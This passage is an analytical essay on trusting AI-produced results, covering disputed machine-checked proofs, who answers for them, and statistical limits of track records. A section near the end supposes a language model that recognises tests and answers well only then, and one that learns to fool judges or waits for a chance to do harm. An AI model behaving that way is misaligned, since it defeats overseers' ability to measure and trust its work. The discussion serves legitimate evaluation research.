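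A computer-checked proof can still be disputed when nobody has vetted the statement in advance. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) compares two OpenAI results. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Five mathematicians published a human-checked version the same day, and the wider community soon accepted it. In August, OpenAI published a Lean proof that Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups, is false. A critic claimed that the groups in the proof lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI disagreed, others found an apparent error in the criticism, and the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later.

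The formal statement includes the disputed property, so a valid proof must show that the groups have that property, unless a definition is wrong. The statement is only 223 lines long, but it includes 22 definitions written specifically for it. Judging them takes a specialist in the subject who also reads Lean, and OpenAI recorded only that AI agents had reviewed the work. Kallel and El Louadi explain that someone who reads a proof line by line also notices whether its statement makes sense. Automated checking removes the need for that reading, so this extra check on the statement is lost.

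They also argue that software can never take over this check. Software could compare a formal statement with an informal question only if the question were formalized too, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was faithful. It follows that the process has to end in a judgement of meaning that no formal derivation can supply, but not that the judge must be human. Whether an AI can judge meaning reliably is an empirical question, and AI translators still make many mistakes.

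DeMillo and Lipton's second objection is that every checker needs a checker. To accept a Lean proof, they say, a mathematician must trust the language model, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that reading a program's code isn't enough to trust it, because the tools that compile it could be corrupt. But nobody has to trust the language model, since its proof still has to pass the kernel. DeMillo and Lipton also blame shared blind spots for the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but the two checkers failed because of unrelated bugs. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection, and a fault would stay hidden only if it affected every checker that people ran on a proof.

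This objection does refute the claim that Lean provides absolute certainty. But human readers can't provide it either, so the question is which kind of check misses fewer errors. In 1993 a referee found a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took a year to repair. But the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture could not check all of its computations and reportedly described themselves as "99% certain". The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found a mistake in one of his own key lemmas years after publishing it. He thought nobody had caught it because people do not check a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

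Fukui, a psychiatrist, describes a smaller case from his own experience. He submitted a sixty-page proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the error, saying that claimed proofs of this result nearly always contain a hidden one, and suggested that Fukui write the proof in Lean with the help of AI. One step could not be proved. Fukui had shown that certain polynomials were not squares and concluded that they never took square values, which doesn't follow. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but when t is 0 it equals 1, which is a square. The reviewer was right that the proof was wrong, and Fukui had to state the claim he hadn't proved when he wrote the proof in Lean.

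A readable proof isn't necessarily more likely to be correct. When Levent Alpöge released the AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, its written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the hypothesis appeared at about the same time. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft.

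### What is missing when nobody understands a proof?

The other objections would stand even if every certified theorem were true. One comes from DeMillo and Lipton, who say that a machine-checked proof transmits a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". People value proofs because they can use the techniques in them on other problems. If a graduate student can't learn anything from a proof, its usefulness is "effectively zero".

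A theorem's truth can be useful even if nobody understands the proof. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that always works if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's Lean code proves that form too, so anyone can now rely on the test without knowing how the proof works. DeMillo and Lipton reply that results which assume a conjecture are valid whether or not it is true. That is true of the statement "if the hypothesis is true, the test works", but someone using the test needs to know that it works.

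Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a more careful version of this argument in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI company that treats famous problems as a benchmark can produce solutions without this understanding, and may leave no time to isolate new methods or credit earlier work. The medallists fear that the mass production of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

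This is a strong argument about the purpose of mathematics, but it gives no reason to think any particular theorem is false. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. He adds that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing results, so it is odd to blame machines for becoming good at producing them.

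De Toffoli and Duede hold that the point of a proof is to give people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. They say a proof can do this only if people can understand it and share it with one another. Nobody yet understands the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it doesn't give anyone that kind of reason. The certificate can still give people an excellent reason of a different kind. De Toffoli and Duede admit that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians trust one another about work outside their own fields.

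Their standard also depends on what a person could check "in principle", and that can change quickly. Fukui reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, and that five days later other people had produced a version with 112,827. At one minute per line, the original would take about 145 working years to read and the shorter version less than one. Even with the shorter version, the reader would have to work out the steps that Lean fills in automatically. Surveyability is therefore a matter of degree, and it can increase without any change in whether the theorem is true.

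The mathematician Benjamin Friedman sets a stricter standard in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them. In his view, mathematicians gain knowledge by trying to refute a claim and failing. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can cross at no more than two. A mathematician who relies on Lean instead of trying to refute the claim doesn't gain that insight.

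"Authority" is a slightly misleading word for a check that anyone with enough computing power can repeat. Still, Friedman is right that a person who reads the certificate has evidence about a machine but hasn't followed the argument. If knowing a theorem requires following its proof, mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they use. It seems better to say they know these theorems but don't understand why they are true.

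The definition of proof does not settle whether a correct proof is enough if nobody understands it. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) cites David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A Lean proof comes much closer to this than a journal article does, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article strictly in Hilbert's system. He contrasts proofs with software. People count a chess program as a program if it runs, even though nobody can find its chess insight in the numbers inside it. Mathematicians could treat proofs the same way, but they would still want the insight.

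### Verification first, understanding later

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in the other Proofs and Prompts response that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. His example of a proof too large for one person is the classification of finite simple groups, which fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred people. In 1983 mathematicians announced that it was complete, but a gap remained until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in more than 1,200 pages. No referee read the whole proof. By comparison, a Lean certificate for a theorem whose proof nobody has read is a good basis for further work.

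The comparison is imperfect because somebody has understood each part of the classification, even if nobody has understood it all. A new AI proof may have parts that nobody has understood. After OpenAI's release, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz read its proof of the unique games conjecture, a problem she had worked on for much of her career. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her as saying it "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". The proof had a Lean certificate, which gave her good reason to believe the theorem but little help in following the argument.

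People can sometimes close this gap quickly. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis considered polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if such a polynomial has degree d, meaning no term multiplies more than d inputs together, and its output varies substantially, then some input must have a fairly large influence on the output, however many inputs there are.

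This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" after T reads of its data is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential unread input until the answer hardly depends on the rest. A quantum computer then usually wouldn't be able to answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads.

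In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that it had obtained with an internal Claude model. The proof shows that some input has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he hasn't understood the proof yet but believes it because it has a Lean certificate and experts have worked through it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition for others to learn from.

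The certificate makes a mistake in the proof very unlikely. The experts' work adds a second check, which also covers whether the theorem is the right one, and makes the ideas available for other problems. Aaronson had to rely on the experts' judgment, although the conjecture bears his name. In 2019 he wrote about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

Understanding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis will probably take much longer. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Three days after the certification, mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to write a human-readable proof. An early 265-page guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. Fukui calls the remaining work an "understanding debt" and notes that the current system gives people little credit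 for doing it. McBurnett reports that the mathematician Terence Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on explaining proofs and finding better ones.

### Who answers for the result?

A theorem can be correct, and even understood, without anyone taking responsibility for it. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that the AI companies' way of producing proofs "seems designed to excuse humans from responsibility" for scientific work. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines make authors primarily responsible for the correctness of their papers. But OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its October papers, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding his own release.

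People have nevertheless taken responsibility for parts of the Riemann result. The Lean and Mathlib communities will lose some of their reputation if the statement or the proof they certified turns out to be wrong. They didn't have to understand the argument to certify it responsibly. Nobody can yet answer questions about why the proof works, and whoever explains it will have to answer them.

Several proposals would assign such jobs more clearly. Kallel and El Louadi want a named expert to certify that each formal statement means what it should, and they want journals to record who did it. DeMillo and Lipton challenge companies to send someone to an American Mathematical Society meeting, which accepts all reasonable proposals for short talks, to explain one result, defend its definitions and take questions. The company's reputation would suffer if the result turned out to be wrong. These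 measures could also improve reliability, since people check more carefully when they have something to lose.

As Liu and colleagues argue, even if an AI could verify itself perfectly, high-stakes work would still need a person to answer for it. Under their proposal, this person need not be the user. They suggest recording what an AI has learned as separate claims, each with its evidence, its limits and the name of whoever validated it. In their example, an engineer called Alice confirms that a common way of managing database connections causes faults in busy web services. Bob later finds an exception and adds it to the record. Other engineers can rely on the claim without repeating Alice's work, and they know whom to ask if it fails.

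European law takes a similar approach to oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on them, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Article 14 doesn't require those people to follow every step of the system's reasoning. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

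## Can a track record replace both human checking and internal consistency?

Lean can't check most of the conclusions AI systems reach, and many depend on more steps than anyone could read. People could still have good reason to accept such a conclusion if the system that produced it has usually been right. On this view, nobody has to follow the reasoning, and the system's outputs don't have to support one another. But somebody has to find out how often the system was right, using evidence other than the system's own claims.

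### Why nobody can inspect every step

Philosophers first worked out this answer for computer simulations, such as climate or epidemic models. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These are roughly the steps that matter for whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all these elements.

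A student who doesn't understand a microscope can learn optics, so the microscope's opacity is temporary. But someone who checked one operation per second would need about 32 million years to check a simulation with 10¹⁵ operations. Slowing the computer down would make every step visible in principle, but Humphreys thought philosophers of science should ask what people can do in practice.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes a further problem with machine learning, which is that people can't tell which of a program's many variables and functions matter for a particular output. Anyone can check a single multiplication inside a language model without learning what it contributes to the answer.

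A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) suggests treating opacity as a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the effort of monitoring the process that produced it. It adds that human minds are often opaque to one another in the same sense.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapted reliabilism, the theory that the story of Roxanne's fuel gauge was meant to embarrass. In their version, *computational reliabilism*, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation produces trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow it. Unlike ordinary reliabilists, they also expect researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods that they used to establish this. They list four sources of such trust:

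- Verification and validation: verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis: researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result.
- A history of successes and failures: programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop ones that haven't.
- Expert knowledge: specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether a result is plausible.

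Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic. In climate science, however, data are too scarce for thorough validation, so researchers have to rely more on expertise.

Robustness analysis is a form of cross-model agreement, so it too can miss errors that the models share. In Durán and Formanek's example, researchers simulated a flu epidemic in Italy in two ways, one following individual people and the other following connected regional populations. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak and differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would infect. But both started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in those conditions. That would require comparison with real epidemics. The demand for reasons also brings back the regress problem, and Durán and Formanek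 say they can't answer where the chain of reasons ends.

Durán's 2025 version covers machine learning and sorts the evidence into three groups. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy on new data and error handling. The second is scientific practice, which covers expert knowledge and how well the program's concepts fit established theories. The third, which goes beyond the 2018 list, is scrutiny by a wider community through debate, replication and further experiments.

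Durán added to the list because a program can score well and still deserve no trust. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals". It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where guessing scores 0.5. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán objects that the network had no connection with any theory of crime, so it gave no reason to believe that a particular person was a criminal.

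People can rely on a well-tested instrument before anyone understands it, so a lack of theory can't be the whole explanation. The labels were a more basic problem. "Criminal" meant that a person had a conviction or was wanted by the police, and both depend partly on whom the police pursue. The network had a good record of predicting that label, but its makers claimed that it could detect criminality itself.

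### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose a tester draws 300 questions at random from those a model will face and finds no errors in its answers. If the model were wrong 1% of the time, it would get all 300 right with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make a clean result less likely. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

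In general, if a model makes no errors in n cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate p is below about 3/n, because the chance of seeing no errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 0.05 when p is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes this *rule of three* from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. One error in 300 cases would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%. Showing that a model errs less than once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 cases without an error.

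The probability that this model's error rate is below 1% also depends on what the tester knew beforehand, so the 95% isn't that probability. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend including such knowledge, especially when a test finds no errors. Suppose the tester treats experience with similar models as equivalent to 100 earlier cases with five errors. Adding the 300 clean cases gives five errors in 400, an estimated error rate of 1.25%.

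The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly notes that a report of no side effects means little unless the researchers looked for them thoroughly. After one of the models described earlier was trained on human approval, readers accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers. If judges who missed errors at that rate rejected none of 300 answers, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 2.8% instead of 1%. If the judges shared all of the model's mistakes, the calculation would give no limit.

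Finally, the cases must be independent and have a constant probability of error, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. A model that does well on average may do badly on one kind of case. If only 30 of the 300 questions concern children, answering all of them correctly puts the error rate for children below about 10%. Selective reporting matters too. If a developer tests 20 models that are each wrong 1% of the time, about one of them will answer all 300 correctly by luck.

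### When new cases differ from the tested ones

The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first launch, in 1996, because of software that had always worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the 16 bits the program had reserved for it. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) notes that formal verification would have found the fault. The successful Ariane 4 flights couldn't reveal it because none had produced such a large number.

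Durán's remedy is to state the conditions under which a track record applies and suspend trust when they change. For example, a face-recognition program tested on uncovered faces no longer counts as reliable when people start wearing surgical masks, until the masks come off or someone tests a version that can handle them. This is sensible when people notice the change, but they often won't know which conditions matter for a language model that answers questions on almost any subject.

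What counts as a correct answer sometimes changes too. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States but that only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. He concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. Doctors in different countries may also have good reasons to prefer different treatments, so a recommendation they disagree with isn't necessarily wrong.

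### Questions that nobody can mark

A track record covers only questions that somebody could check, while people most want help with questions they can't check. Suppose people can check half of the questions a model receives, and the model correctly answers all 300 questions in a random sample from that half. Its error rate on that half is probably below 1%. But the sample includes no questions from the other half, so the overall error rate could be as high as about 50%.

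The usual response is to assume that a system that is right where people can check will also be right where they can't. Testers can examine part of this assumption by comparing error rates on checkable questions of different difficulty. If the error rate is 1% on easy questions, 3% on harder ones and 9% on the hardest, they shouldn't expect 1% on questions that are harder still. Transfer from easy to hard tasks can also vary between models, as it did in the stress tests of coherence training.

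Even with a steady error rate, a model might have learned to give the answers that a well-informed judge would accept rather than true answers. The two differ only where the judge would be fooled, so a track record made up of questions the judge can mark correctly cannot distinguish them.

However, answers that seem impossible to mark are often just expensive to mark. A laboratory can't make and test all 10,000 molecules that a model recommends, but it can test 300 chosen at random, and the rule of three then applies to the whole list. The laboratory has to draw the sample from the full list, not just from the molecules that are easiest to make, because those may also be the easiest to predict.

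Experiments can also be used to check answers without anyone following the reasoning. In 2020 AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, entered CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have recently determined but not yet published. The predictions are then compared with the laboratory measurements. According to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, an essay by a researcher in the field, the program did so well that the organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. That record doesn't automatically extend to other problems, such as predicting how several proteins fit together.

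In other cases, people can store a model's forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known. Such a record is especially useful because it covers answers that nobody could check when the model gave them. But a forecast about the next ten years takes ten years to score, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. The old model's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that they are alike.

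Outcomes can also mislead if people act on the predictions. Durán describes a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were in danger and rated those with asthma as low risk. The finding was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in care. Doctors would assume that the program compared patients under the same care. If a hospital used the prediction to send asthma patients home, they would lose the care that had made the prediction true.

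Some questions will never have an outcome or experiment to check an answer against. Nobody can observe how an economy would have developed if its central bank had made a different decision, or measure whether a moral principle is correct. On such questions, an AI's track record elsewhere gives at most indirect support for its answers, so people have to judge the arguments.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

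A record can also mislead if the system can tell a test from ordinary use. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. The tests accurately measured emissions under test conditions, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

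A language model could pick up similar cues, such as an unusually tidy problem or a file with an invented company's name. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always answers those correctly, but gets 10% of everything else wrong. It will make errors on only 1% of tests, and has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. Passing all 300 is therefore evidence only that its error rate in ordinary use is below about 10%. If it recognises every test, we can't infer any limit on that rate from its results.

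Testing on more questions of the same kind won't help. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, and the equivalent for a model is checking random samples of its ordinary work afterwards. Delayed outcomes also help, because reviewers can use them to check forecasts made in ordinary use, without a separate test for the model to recognise. A system might still behave well until it had an unusual opportunity to do harm. No sample of ordinary work would include that opportunity, and the system might recognise a staged version as a test.

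### Can scientists rely on a system that nobody understands?

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, objects that science needs more than reliability. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and many philosophers hold that this requires trust in a moral sense. Trust of this kind can be betrayed, whereas a rope that breaks only disappoints us. A biologist who uses a microscope she doesn't understand trusts its designers, who do understand it. Koskinen argues that no one has that understanding of an essentially opaque AI, so the chain of trust is broken.

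She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque programs, but says they ignore the difference between trust and reliance. She also points out that people notice only some errors. If an image classifier labels a seagull a toaster, a scientist will probably catch it, but they wouldn't know to look for a less obvious mistake that could be just as harmful.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2. He argues that scientists need good empirical evidence, properly gathered by trustworthy researchers, that the program is reliable for a given purpose, but they don't need to trust that anyone understands it. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that human minds are opaque too. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to features of a scan, her training and her past accuracy, but can't be sure nothing else influenced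 her. Peters thinks developers can take responsibility for an opaque model by testing which features affect its answers and retraining it. Peters also thinks trust can come in degrees.

Koskinen responds to the comparison with minds by arguing that scientists accept a colleague's claim based on a public justification that others can examine, not on what happened in the colleague's head. An opaque program may not supply such a justification. This difference is real, but a well-run blind test is also public, because other scientists can examine how the testers chose the cases and measured the results. The test justifies relying on a type of prediction, though it doesn't explain any single one. Ortmann's reply is therefore convincing for protein shapes, where such tests exist. Koskinen's objection still applies to uses that nobody has tested, and to those where the program makes choices that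 depend on values, such as how to draw the line between two categories of people.

### Where people are still needed

Somebody has to choose the tests behind a track record. The face classifier shows that an impressive score can be worthless if the test measures the wrong thing. AI systems can propose test cases and find gaps, but people have to decide what they want the system to be good at.

The records used to judge a program's answers also need checking. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman called Kathryn because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name. A tester who treated those records as ground truth would have marked the program correct. To spot the error, somebody had to know that people collect medicine for their animals. Durán wants scientific and public debate to be able to override other evidence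 that a program is reliable in such cases, and calls this "a partial return to a human-centric epistemology".

People also have to decide how many errors are acceptable, and of what kind. In a 2020 lecture, Humphreys argued that a single terrible mistake can justify withdrawing trust from a program with an excellent record. Durán gives the example of a program that identifies the wrong person as a criminal suspect, and proposes running it again under similar conditions. If the mistake recurs, it is probably systematic. Otherwise, it may have been bad luck, which wouldn't make the program unreliable.

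Distinguishing random mistakes from systematic ones helps to diagnose the fault, but either kind can put an innocent person in prison. It seems better to count both and weigh them by the harm they do. A program that makes a €10 mistake in one case out of ten costs €1 per case on average. One that makes a €1 million mistake in one case out of a thousand costs €1,000 per case, although it is right far more often. Some harms have no agreed price, and the people who bear them are often not the ones who benefit from the program. We can use sampling to estimate how many innocent people a police force would arrest by relying on a program, but people who can be held accountable should decide whether to accept that number.
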